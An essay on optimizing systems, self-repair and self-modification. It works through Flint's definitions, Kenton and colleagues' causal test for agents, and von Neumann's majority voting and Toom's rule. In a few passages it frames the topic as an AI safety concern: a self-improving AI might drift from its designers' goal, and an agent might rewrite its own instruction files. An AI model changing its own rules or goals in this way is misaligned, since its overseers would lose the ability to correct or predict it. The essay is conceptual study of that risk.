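# Self-modifying and self-repairing systems: when the optimizer is also what is optimized

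## What is an optimizing system, and what are its optimizer and its object?

A self-repairing system recovers from damage by its own operation, and a self-modifying system changes the rules by which it operates. Living things repair themselves all the time, and software can both repair and modify itself. AI safety researchers care about these systems because an AI that improves its own design might go on to improve faster and faster, and might lose the goal its designers gave it along the way. A system that works on itself cannot always be divided into a part that improves and a part that is improved, though people usually state both worries as if it could.

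In an optimizing system, the *optimizer* is the part that steers and the *object* is the part it steers. When a robot carries a vase to a table, the robot is the optimizer and the vase is the object. When someone saws down a tree and the stump sends up a new trunk, the optimizer and object are hard to tell apart. They are also hard to tell apart when a software agent (a language model plus the code that lets it run commands and edit files) rewrites the files that hold its own instructions, because those files are part of the agent. *Mara Chain* (2026) describes the ordinary version of such editing, in which an optimizer adds, removes and rewrites the prompts, scripts and source code of a target system, within a set of files that the user specifies. The optimizer is separate from those files, but it would not be if a user gave it its own directory to edit.

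### A ball in a valley, and a bottle cap

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* without referring to an optimizer. It is a physical system that tends toward a small set of configurations from a wider set of starting points, even when disturbed on the way. The system includes both whatever does the steering and whatever it steers, and a configuration is an arrangement of the whole system.

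Flint's simplest example is a ball in a valley. Released anywhere on the slopes, the ball rolls to the bottom, or to one of several low points if the ground is uneven. Those resting places are the *target set*, and the starting places from which the ball reaches them make up the *basin of attraction*. A *perturbation* is an outside change to the system while it runs, such as a kick to the rolling ball. After a modest kick, the ball still ends at the bottom. A kick over the rim takes it out of the basin, and Flint says that such a system "dies". The system tolerates little besides kicks. If the ball is carved into a cube, for example, it stays where it is.

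Many systems don't meet the definition. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A nudged satellite follows a new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one.

The bottle cap is the best-known case where a definition of optimization fails. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Daniel Filan, 2018) uses it against definitions that say a system optimizes for a goal if the goal does better than it would with the system absent or randomly scrambled. Filan gives Abram Demski much of the credit, and restated this type of definition in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. By that test, a cap optimizes for water in the bottle, which is silly. Flint's definition rules the cap out because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and because nothing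 in the system brings back a molecule that ends up outside.

Flint's definition depends heavily on the word "small", which he does not define precisely. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, applied his ideas to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, where they could define a basin exactly. They listed several ways to measure the size of a target set (a count of its members, the number of live cells, the complexity of its description) but did not settle on one. They also initially counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because stray cells that cannot survive vanish from it. They withdrew the example after noticing that such cells also vanish from the empty areas around any finite pattern, which would make every finite pattern an optimizing system.

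### Robustness, duality, retargetability

One of Flint's three measures of an optimizing system is *robustness*, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large, while still heading for the same target set. A ball rolling into a valley stops if a wall blocks its path. If we add a robot whose task is to bring the ball to the bottom, the robot lifts the ball over the wall, so the two together are more robust than the ball alone. But the robot also adds weaknesses. A single flipped bit in its memory can disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change stops a ball from rolling.

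*Duality* is the degree to which a system divides into an optimizer (Flint writes "engine") and an object. The robot and its vase divide cleanly. The robot adjusts if somebody moves the vase, but cutting a critical wire in the robot leaves the vase where it is permanently.

*Retargetability* is the degree to which a tiny change can give the system a new target set while it keeps optimizing. The robot stores the vase's destination in a few memory registers, and changing the numbers in them makes it deliver the vase somewhere else just as reliably. No tiny change gives the ball a new target set in this way. Flint places the tree in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic edit in every cell.

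Krakovna and Kumar found duality and retargetability hard to tell apart and formalized only retargetability, but a tree's growth offers at least one way to separate them. A tree begins as a single cell, and one edit to that cell would change every leaf of the grown tree, so the tree is far more retargetable at that stage than later. Yet the single cell is arguably no easier to split into optimizer and object than the grown tree is.

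Krakovna and Kumar also suspected that robustness and retargetability trade off, because a system that is easy to retarget on purpose can also be retargeted by accident. Their example is a pattern in the Game of Life that works as a computer, with an input tape that determines what it computes. A small change to the tape gives the pattern a new target, but if the surroundings cause that change, the pattern misses its original target.

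### Does the tree have an optimizer?

Flint imagines a tree in a closed region a hundred metres on each side, with soil below and air above. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached full size, whatever the pattern of its branches. The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree in it, even one that is still a seed in the ground. The tree resumes growing toward full size if it loses leaves or a branch, if the soil is shifted, or even if its trunk is cut at the base. The region with the tree in it is therefore an optimizing system. Flint thought in 2020 that no machine could recover from comparable damage.

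Flint argues, it seems correctly, that natural selection is not the optimizer of a growing tree. The optimizer, if there is one, should be a physical part of the region, as the robot is a physical part of the room with the vase. The region holds only one tree, so selection has no population to work on. Selection may explain how such a tree came to exist, but it does not drive this tree's growth, just as the factory that built the robot does not carry the vase.

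DNA is a better candidate. It stays the same through the tree's life, and a tiny change to it can disable the tree, much as a tiny change to a robot's code can disable the robot. Flint replies that the tree keeps a copy in each cell, so damage to a few copies hardly matters. He adds that a strand of DNA does nothing alone, since it needs the cell's machinery to make proteins and the whole tree to gather water and energy.

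The first reply is weak because a robot with a thousand synchronized copies of its code could lose a few of them and the code would still control it. The second reply shows that DNA alone is not the optimizer, but Flint himself says that the robot's code alone is not the optimizer of the vase either; the whole robot is. So a critic can answer that, in the tree's case, the optimizer is the whole tree and the object is the soil, water and air that it turns into wood.

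The problem with that answer is that the wood becomes part of the tree, whereas a vase that a robot puts on a table does not become part of the robot. A new leaf collects light that the tree uses to grow the next leaf, so the object being optimized soon becomes part of the optimizer, and any division between them is temporary. Flint makes the point differently, comparing the question to asking which of a planet and its star does the orbiting. The comparison is fair but leaves out that the part that steers grows out of the part being steered, as it also does in an agent that edits its own code.

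### How improbable is the result?

An older proposal starts from the optimizer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) assumes an agent or process whose preferences rank the possible outcomes. It divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then takes the base-two logarithm to get the amount of optimization in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, eight divided by two is four, and the base-two logarithm of four is two, so the result represents two bits of optimization. When there are infinitely many outcomes, a default probability distribution replaces the count. Two bits then mean that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance of coming about by default.

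Flint's definition requires neither a ranking nor a default. The ranking may be the smaller problem. We can rank a tree's states by height without supposing that the tree wants anything. Alex Altair, in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, argued that optimization requires only that a state move up some ordering, and that agents need a utility function (numbers for how much better one outcome is than another) because they have to choose between gambles. But with an arbitrary ranking, any result could count as a success. Yudkowsky guarded against this by requiring that the assumption of a mind with certain preferences shorten the total description of what one observes.

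The default is harder to define. For the robot, it is what happens to the vase with no robot in the room. The tree has no part that could be removed to leave the object behind. If the default is a random arrangement of all the atoms in the region, a full-grown tree is so improbable that it scores an enormous number of bits. If the default is a region with a healthy sapling in it, a full-grown tree is close to certain and scores close to zero. A measure that compares the world with and without the optimizer therefore gives no settled answer when the optimizer and the object are the same matter.

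Yudkowsky's and Flint's accounts of perturbation are closer than Flint's contrast suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that describing a system in terms of optimization works better than explaining it mechanically when disturbing the system ruins one's predictions of its intermediate steps but not of a narrow final outcome. This condition is very nearly robustness, but Yudkowsky offered it as a rule for when observers should use the concept of optimization, while Flint treats robustness as a property of the system itself.

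### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, raised several objections in a review of Flint's essay. She argued that the definition is not new, because dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change by a fixed rule, already has the *attractor*, a set of states toward which a system evolves from a range of starting points. She also argued that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. She is right about both, and Flint's essay itself makes the link to attractors. The redundant words are still useful as a reminder that an investigator can test a system by disturbing it and watching where it goes.

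Kosoy's main complaint is that the definition omits learning. She holds that an agent can steer any of a whole class of universes without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria and a warming climate cannot, and a theory of "optimization risks" that ignored this difference would group pandemics and runaway global warming with AI. Flint does say that goal-directed agents are a narrower class than optimizing systems, but he does not explain what sets them apart, so his definition falls short as an account of agency. The definition and its three measures still apply to the question of whether a system divides into an optimizer and an object, because that question does not depend on learning.

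Kosoy also finds a target set too crude, because a state is either in the set or out of it, while a utility function can rank every state from better to worse. Flint partly concedes this in his own example of a person trying to make money, who has no final bank balance to reach. The objection is strongest for self-improvement, because a system that keeps getting better may have no final state either. Utility functions also have a drawback, which is that with enough freedom in choosing one, we can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of something.

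### Repairing a state and changing a rule

Flint's essay includes a short program that makes the remaining distinction easy to see. The program finds the square root of two. It holds a current estimate, x, and in each round it subtracts 0.001 times the slope 4x(x² − 2). From a starting estimate of 1 the first round gives 1.004, and later rounds close in on 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through, the program works its way back to the same answer. (Flint counts every number the computer can represent as part of the basin, which is too generous. Overwrite the estimate with 100 and the next value is about −3,899, and the one after that is far worse.)

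Suppose somebody changes the 2 in the code to a 3. The program still runs smoothly, but it now converges on the square root of three. The program corrected the overwritten x, which was part of its state, but nothing in it corrects the change to the 2, which is part of a rule.

In *self-repair*, a system's own operation returns it to an earlier working configuration. In *self-modification*, a system's own operation changes its rules, not only its state. The sawn tree repairs itself. Its cells follow the same genome as before, and it ends up in the same target set, though with different branches. The agent that rewrites its instructions modifies itself, and it will make its next edit by following the instructions it wrote in its last one.

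The distinction depends on how one describes the system. In a physical computer, the code is also a pattern in memory cells, and the laws of physics that govern those cells never change, so a "rule" here can only mean a part of the configuration that ordinarily stays fixed and determines how the rest changes. The distinction also depends on the *system boundary*, which separates the system from its surroundings. When an agent edits its instruction files, the edit is self-modification if the boundary includes both the agent and the files, but an action on the outside world if it includes only the language model. Some cases are mixed, such as a program that detects corruption in its own code and restores a backup. The program changes its rules, but it can check the result against an earlier version. An agent that writes new rules has no such original, so it needs some other standard for telling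 a good change from a bad one.

A system can sometimes stay robust with less effort by changing its rules. *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems* (2026) models a population of interacting units whose target is a distribution with two peaks and a barrier between them. When a disturbance puts too many units on one side, feedback can push them back across, but this takes a lot of effort because it works against the system's passive dynamics. If such disturbances are frequent, it can take less effort to change the landscape in which the units drift. The population then recovers faster at first but levels off short of the target distribution. In the model, an outer round of optimization selects the new landscape. A system that selected it by itself would be rewriting its own rules, giving up its exact target to recover better.

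The standard ideal of a rational agent excludes such a case. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model, weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this model dualist because it treats its own policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same pieces as the rest of it, so she can improve herself but can also spoil her original goals in the attempt.

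## How can one tell which part of a system does the optimizing?

One way to find the part of a system that does the optimizing is to perturb the parts one at a time and see which changes the system corrects. The square-root program in Flint's *The ground of optimization* suits this experiment better than the robot with its vase, because the program has few parts and school algebra is enough to work out the effect of perturbing each one.

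### Perturbing the square-root program

The program looks for an x that makes the objective (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The objective is zero at √2 and at −√2, so it has two valleys, with a hump between them at x = 0. In each round the program replaces x with

x − s·4x(x² − 2),

where 4x(x² − 2) is the slope of the objective and s is the step size, which Flint sets to 0.001. The program stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size.

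Not every starting estimate leads to the root. With s = 0.001, the new estimate equals x(1.008 − 0.004x²). The factor in brackets is positive when x² is below 252, so a positive start below about 15.9 stays positive and ends at √2. A start of 16 overshoots zero on the first step and ends at −√2. A start of 22 goes to −20.4, then to 13.5, and ends at √2. Beyond about 22.4, where x² exceeds 502, every step lands further from zero than the last. From 100, the estimate is nearly 200 digits long after five rounds, and Python stops with an overflow error. Negative starts do the same with the signs reversed. From exactly zero, the program stops at once and prints 0, because the slope at the top of the hump is zero.

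The program corrects changes to x, within limits, but not changes to s. Suppose x is √2 plus a small error. One round multiplies the error by 1 − 16s, which is 0.984 for Flint's step size, so each further correct digit takes about 143 rounds. If s is above 1/8, the multiplier is below −1, and each round overshoots the root by more than the error it started with. If someone changes s to 0.2 when x is 1, the next estimates are 1.8, 0.0144 and 0.0374, and x never settles on the root. If s is negative, such as −0.001, x moves from 1 to 0, the top of the hump. Flint imagines the same accident in a robot, where someone flips the sign of a calculation and the robot takes its ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest.

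Changing the constant 2 to 3 makes the program compute √3. But the constant appears twice in Flint's code, in the line for the slope and in a line that computes the objective. The update never uses the objective, so overwriting the objective's value at any time has no effect on the result. A part can therefore survive a perturbation either because the system corrects it, as with x, or because nothing depends on it.

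According to this experiment, x is the object, and the step size, the constant and the update line make up the optimizer. Unfortunately, the experiment also counts the power supply as part of the optimizer, because nothing in the program compensates when someone unplugs the computer. Filan raised the same difficulty by asking whether the liver of a person trying to make money is an optimizer for money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint answers that such questions need not have an answer. The program allows a slightly better reply. Unplugging the computer stops the program, while changing the constant makes it converge just as reliably on a different number, and no change to the power supply will make it compute √3. Retargetability thus distinguishes the part that holds the target from parts that the system merely needs. It helps less with the step size, because changing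 the step size can ruin or reverse the search but can't aim it at √3.

### Adding a rule that adjusts the step size

A simple remedy for a bad step size s is to reject any step that raises the objective, restore x and halve s. From x = 1 and s = 0.2, the first step takes x to 1.8, where the objective is about 1.54, up from 1. The program rejects that step and halves s to 0.1, and the next step takes x to 1.4, where the objective is 0.0016. After that, x converges to √2.

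| Change while the program runs | Fixed step size | With the halving rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x becomes 3 | returns to √2 | returns to √2 |
| x becomes 100 | diverges and crashes | rejects five steps, then settles on −√2 |
| s becomes 0.2, with x at 1 | never settles on a root | halves s once, then reaches √2 |
| s becomes −0.001, with x at 1 | slides to 0 | rejects every step and stays at 1 |
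| s becomes 0 | stays where it is | stays where it is |
| 2 becomes 3 throughout | goes to √3 | goes to √3 |
| "halve" becomes "double" | has no such rule | works until it rejects a step, then gets stuck |

The step size s still steers x, but now the halving rule also adjusts s. The rule can shrink s but never enlarge it, so after the excursion to 100, s stays at 1/32 of its old value, and the program needs about 32 times as many rounds for each further digit.

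The objective, which did nothing in Flint's version, now decides which steps the program keeps. Suppose somebody changes the 2 to a 3 in the objective only. The slope still moves x towards √2, but the program rejects any step that raises the altered objective, which is lowest at √3. Starting from 1, the program reaches √2, because every step also brings x closer to √3. Starting from 3, it stalls near √3, because moving further towards √2 would raise the altered objective. Starting from 1.5, it cannot move. The same edit has no effect in the fixed-step program.

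Nothing protects the halving rule. If somebody changes "halve" to "double" while s is 0.001 and x is 1, the program still reaches √2, since it never has to reject a step. The damage shows only later, when a step size is too large and each rejection makes it larger. A programmer could add a checker that restores the rule from a stored copy, but then nothing would check the checker or the copy. Each added layer moves the unprotected part up one level, which suggests that some part of any such system has to stay fixed.

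The move can still be worthwhile. Flint's step size has to suit the starting point, and 0.001 is too large for a start at 100. The halving rule is the same for every starting point, so nobody has a reason to change it, which makes it easier to protect.

### Would the part have been different if its effects had been?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. They proposed this test, which does not depend on repair, partly because Flint's account leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They did not think retargetability could identify that part, since changing almost any variable in a causal diagram changes the outcome.

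Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It goes left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right the mouse finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and by going left 30% of the time. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, the two percentages swap. A mouse that has had a chance to learn this will switch to going left, so it passes the test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would have been the same size even if the pipe had been wider.

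To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) with a *mechanism* variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's policy is the mechanism of its choice, and the slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism of its position. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to some other mechanism and that response disappears once the variable no longer affects anything. A similar test separates ends from means. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means.

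A thermostat on its own fails the test for being an agent, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a policy by trial and reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

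The square-root program is like the thermostat if we treat each step as its action. If the computer adds the step instead of subtracting it, the program carries on as before while x moves away from the root. But if we treat the printed answer as the action and the objective as its score, the program passes the causal test. When the score becomes (x² − 3)², it prints 1.732 instead of 1.414. If the score did not depend on the answer at all, the slope would be zero everywhere and the program would print its starting estimate whatever the constant was, so the response to the constant disappears when it should. On this reading, the constant is a fact about the world to which the answer adapts, rather than part of the optimizer. The perturbation experiment placed the constant in the optimizer because a new constant counts as damage in that experiment, whereas in the causal test it counts as new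 information.

The halving rule also makes the step size s depend on the objective. Suppose the program starts from x = 1 with s = 0.002. With the original objective, s stays at 0.002. If the objective is multiplied by 100, the slope is 100 times as steep, the first step again leads to 1.8, and the rule cuts s to 0.001. In the fixed-step program, s stays at 0.002 in both cases. So the rule has turned s from a setting into something like a decision. It falls short of a decision because the proof that the method works assumes agents who choose the best policy open to them, while the halving rule accepts any step size that doesn't make matters worse.

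### A system whose parts share the work

Sometimes the test finds more than one optimizer. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor picks actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as aiming for whatever the critic rates highly, and the critic as aiming for accurate predictions. If we change how actions lead to outcomes but hold everything else fixed, including the critic's predictions, the actor's policy stays the same. When the critic's predictions are free to change, they do respond, but to stay accurate rather than to increase reward.

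So neither component itself aims at reward, but the whole system clearly does, and a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic shows a single agent pursuing reward. The details of the diagram matter for safety. Paul Christiano had pointed to a reasonable-looking diagram in which only the critic counts as an agent, which would wrongly imply that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

### When a policy can act on itself

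In this method, mechanisms may influence one another, and each sets the behaviour of its own variable, but no ordinary variable may influence a mechanism. The discovery algorithm returns an error if it finds such an influence. An agent that edits its own instructions breaks the condition, because the edit is an action and the instructions are part of the policy. The square-root program also breaks it once it has the halving rule, because s is part of the mechanism that produces the next x, and the value of x determines whether the rule halves s.

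Labeling each variable with its round avoids the error. The estimate in one round then affects the step size in the next, and no variable affects its own cause. Kenton and colleagues do this for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in round two depends on its pick and reward in round one. They then drop the first round's pick and reward from the diagram and merge the two rounds' policies into one variable, which leaves an ordinary diagram of a policy that responds to how rewards work.

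Merging the successive versions of a policy makes sense for a learner that settles down, and they specify that one measures a policy after learning has converged. But an agent that keeps rewriting itself may never settle. Merging would also treat the policy that made an edit and the policy that resulted from it as the same thing, when we want to know about the difference between them. For such an agent, it seems better to keep the versions separate by date and test each edit by asking whether the agent would have written something else today if the file had a different effect tomorrow. If the agent learns that tomorrow's version will never open the file, it will stop editing if its aim was to steer its later behaviour, but carry on if it was editing out of habit.

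Ryan Carey, in a comment on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, objected that physical systems do not come with their variables already sorted into ordinary ones and mechanisms. He doubted that there is a right answer to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to explain how to do it. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that a repeated game gives a natural way to sort the variables, as with the bandit. He added that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He suggested the name "proper agents" for those that can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved.

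Everitt's answer is convincing when the same game is played over many rounds. It is weaker for an agent that rewrites its instructions, since a rewrite can change which game it is playing. His idea of proper agents is more useful here. The halving rule moves the square-root program a little closer to being a proper agent, because the program now makes an adjustment that its programmer previously had to make.

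An agent's policy can also affect its payoff without anyone rewriting the policy. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents, where the first agent's action affects only the second's payoff, and the second's action affects the first's. If the second adapts to the first's policy, the first can gain by having the right policy. The algorithm Kenton and colleagues propose then fails to recognise the first as an agent, and they leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers the closely related case of commitment, in which an agent gains an advantage by binding itself to a policy before the game begins.

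### A matter of degree?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, pressed Carey's point further. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and the same causal model can be written with mechanism variables or without them. Written one way, the mouse's world contains an agent, and written the other way it contains none. (MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, so this is partly self-criticism.)

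Their alternative measures, with a number instead of a yes or no, how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For example, suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. If we assume that the mouse wants cheese but is imperfect at pursuing it, our best prediction is also an 80% chance that it goes towards the cheese. The logarithm of the probability we assign to what the mouse does then averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

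The score avoids the dispute about mechanisms but has drawbacks. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would fix this. They say the measure's main drawback is that it describes behaviour only in the conditions observed, and so may not hold in others. That is a serious limit for a system that changes its own rules. Somebody must also name the candidate decision and the candidate goal beforehand, so the measure estimates how strongly a part seems to steer only after we have chosen that part.

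### Where to draw the line

That choice affects the causal test too. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. A diagram with all three shows the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the readings makes the thermometer the goal. All three diagrams are correct, because each describes a different part of the same events.

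Mateusz Bagiński's *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026) defines a *scaffolded agent* as something that has goals but achieves them only by relying on "agentic machinery" that belongs to something else. He adapts the idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, who calls viruses and genes *scaffolded reproducers* because, unlike bacteria, they reproduce only by using machinery that is not their own.

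The term "scaffolded agent" could easily cover everyone. Bagiński says a person with a hammer may count as one, but he sees a difference between the person and a virus. A person has hands and a brain that can find a hammer or a substitute for a wide range of purposes, while a virus drifts until it meets the right kind of cell. A natural boundary around the person includes the flexible equipment, while one around the virus leaves it outside. A hammer is also a poor test case because it contains no machinery for pursuing goals. Bagiński is unsure whether scaffolded agents should be called agents at all and suggests "(scaffolded) optimizer" as a more cautious name.

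Whether the constant in Flint's program is part of the optimizer depends on whether the system includes a programmer who checks the answers. If the system is only the program's text on a disk, nothing in it changes. If it also includes the computer, it corrects x but not the constant. With the programmer included, the system corrects the constant too. She sees 1.732 where she expected 1.414, finds the 3 and changes it back to 2. The constant is then part of what is optimized, not part of the optimizer, because the programmer steers it.

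An AI agent made of a language model and a set of instruction files has the same structure. Engineers call the files and tools around a model its scaffold, but in Bagiński's sense the files are what is scaffolded, and the model is the outside machinery they depend on, as a virus depends on a cell. Swapping the files changes the agent's task, while swapping the model for another of similar ability probably doesn't. To that extent the files hold the target, though they can't pursue it by themselves.

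## How can a machine repair itself when the repairing part can also break?

In the square-root program, the halving rule corrected a bad step size, but nothing corrected the halving rule, and a checker for the rule would have needed a checker of its own. One way out of this regress is to stop looking for a part that never fails. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed that every part of a machine fails now and then, including the parts that check the others, and asked how reliable the whole could still be. (He gave the work as lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956.)

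Von Neumann's example of a machine without repair is a memory that holds one bit by feeding its output back into its input. On each cycle it flips the bit by mistake with probability e. After s cycles the bit is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^s. If e is 0.01, that is about 57% after 100 cycles, and after 500 it is practically a coin toss. He worried less about wrong answers than about irrelevant ones, since the final state of such a memory hardly depends on the bit that was stored.

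### Voting with unreliable voters

A *majority gate* with three inputs outputs whichever value, 0 or 1, at least two of them carry. To use it for repair, we build three copies of a circuit, give them the same data and connect their outputs to the gate. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the gate outputs the opposite of what it should with probability e. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Together these come to

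e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³).

With e = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the output is wrong with probability 0.037. If we build three copies of this whole assembly and vote again, the probability falls to 0.014. Two more rounds lower it to 0.0106 and then 0.0103, where it levels off. The machine then contains 81 copies of the original circuit.

Further rounds cannot bring the error below 0.01, because the last gate fails that often whatever its inputs are. If the copies had been perfect to begin with, voting would have raised the error from zero to 0.01 in the first round and to 0.0103 in the second. The repairer's own failure rate therefore sets a floor, which is the error rate that a round of voting leaves unchanged, ½(1 − √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))), where e is the gate's failure rate.

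| How often the gate fails | Where the error rate settles |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16% | 38% |
| 1/6 (16.7%) or more | 50% |

The floor stays close to the gate's failure rate, e, while that rate is small, then climbs steeply. When e reaches one in six, voting stops working. Suppose each input is right slightly more often than not, with probability ½ + d. The vote multiplies d by at most 1.5, and the gate's own mistakes multiply the result by 1 − 2e. When e is 1/6, the second factor is 2/3 and the two cancel. With a worse gate, every round of repair reduces d, and the output's chance of being right falls towards ½.

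The one-in-six limit applies to gates with three inputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends the calculation to wider gates. By its formula, a five-input majority gate can improve on its inputs if it fails less than about 23% of the time, and a nine-input gate if it fails less than about 30%. The limit approaches 50% as the gates get wider. However wide the gate, its output is still wrong at least as often as the gate fails. The formula also assumes the same failure rate e for every width, which is optimistic because a real nine-input gate would have more parts that could break.

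### Repairing a signal and computing with it

In the calculation so far, the three inputs should agree, so any disagreement shows that something is wrong. When a gate computes something, its inputs may differ even when nothing is wrong. For example, a majority gate with one input fixed at 0 computes "and", so it outputs 1 only if both other inputs are 1. When those inputs are supposed to differ, a single mistake in one of them can change the result. Von Neumann therefore bounded the error of such a gate by e plus the error rates of all three inputs, so errors accumulate from one computing step to the next.

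Von Neumann's remedy was to build everything in triplicate and put voting gates in front of the computing gates. His proof requires each gate to fail less than 0.73% of the time, a much stricter limit than one in six. Gates that fail 1% of the time, which were good enough to restore a signal, are too unreliable for this construction. To get a final error of 2%, the gates may fail only 0.41% of the time. Von Neumann noted that voting more often at each step would relax the 0.73% limit, but the limit of one in six would remain. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) calls the two limits the denoising threshold and the computation threshold.

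The machine's size was a bigger problem than the strictness. Each extra step in the longest chain of gates roughly triples the size, so a computation ten steps deep needs about 59,000 gates. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical and proposed another, *multiplexing*, in which a bundle of many lines carries each message. For example, the message might be 1 if at least four-fifths of the lines carry a 1, and 0 if at most one-fifth do. Anything between counts as a malfunction.

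A multiplexed machine needs two kinds of component. *Executive organs* compute, but they tend to increase the proportion of wrong lines in a bundle. If two input bundles of five lines have one wrong line each, the output bundle can have two. *Restoring organs* correct these errors. A restoring organ splits each line into three, shuffles all the resulting lines and feeds them in threes to majority gates, one gate for each line in the outgoing bundle. Without the shuffling, each gate would receive three branches of the same line, which are always right or wrong together, so the vote would change nothing.

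The share of wrong lines then follows the same formula as before. If 10% of the lines are wrong and the gates fail 1% of the time, about 3.7% are wrong after one restoring organ and 1.4% after two, and the share again settles near 1.03%. But a bundle with 1% of its lines wrong still carries the right message. Among 1,000 lines, about ten would be wrong, and the chance that 200 independent lines fail at once is negligible. The designer can make a wrong message as unlikely as she likes by adding lines. The old floor returns only if somebody reduces the bundle to a single line at the end, because the message then depends on one last gate. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas* reports that von Neumann's method increases the number of gates only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size divided by the permitted error.

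All this assumes that failures are independent, and von Neumann said it would be more realistic to let them depend on one another and on the state of the network. If three copies of a circuit share a design mistake, they all give the same wrong answer, and that answer wins the vote. The model also assumes that the wiring stays intact, so a gate may misfire but is never connected to the wrong neighbour.

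### Toom's rule

Executive and restoring organs consist of the same kinds of gate but have separate jobs. A rule by the mathematician Andrei Toom removes this separation. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) describes it as one of the simplest ways for a *cellular automaton* to store information despite noise. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. In Toom's rule, each cell of a square grid holds 0 or 1. At every step, it takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours.

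Suppose every cell should hold 0, but a block of three by three cells holds 1. The cell in the block's north-east corner has 0s to its north and east, so it changes to 0. At the next step the two cells that bordered it change, and the correction continues diagonally across the block. The number of wrong cells falls from nine to eight, six, three, one and zero. No cell outside the block changes, because none has wrong cells both to its north and to its east. Larger blocks take longer, but every finite island of wrong cells disappears in this way.

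Toom's rule succeeds because it is lopsided, which gives every island of wrong cells a corner where it must shrink. If each cell instead takes a majority vote of itself and its neighbours on all four sides, a two-by-two block of wrong cells lasts for ever, since each cell in the block and two of its neighbours make up three of the five votes. Gács reports that this five-cell voting appears to lose its memory under noise if one kind of mistake is more common than the other, and that even when both are equally common, nobody has proved that it keeps its memory.

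With noise, each cell has a small chance of taking the wrong value at every step. Toom proved that if this chance is small enough, an infinite grid keeps its memory forever. The cells that correct a mistake can make mistakes too, and other cells correct those. Each cell therefore both repairs others and is repaired by them, so a snapshot of the grid can't be divided into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes.

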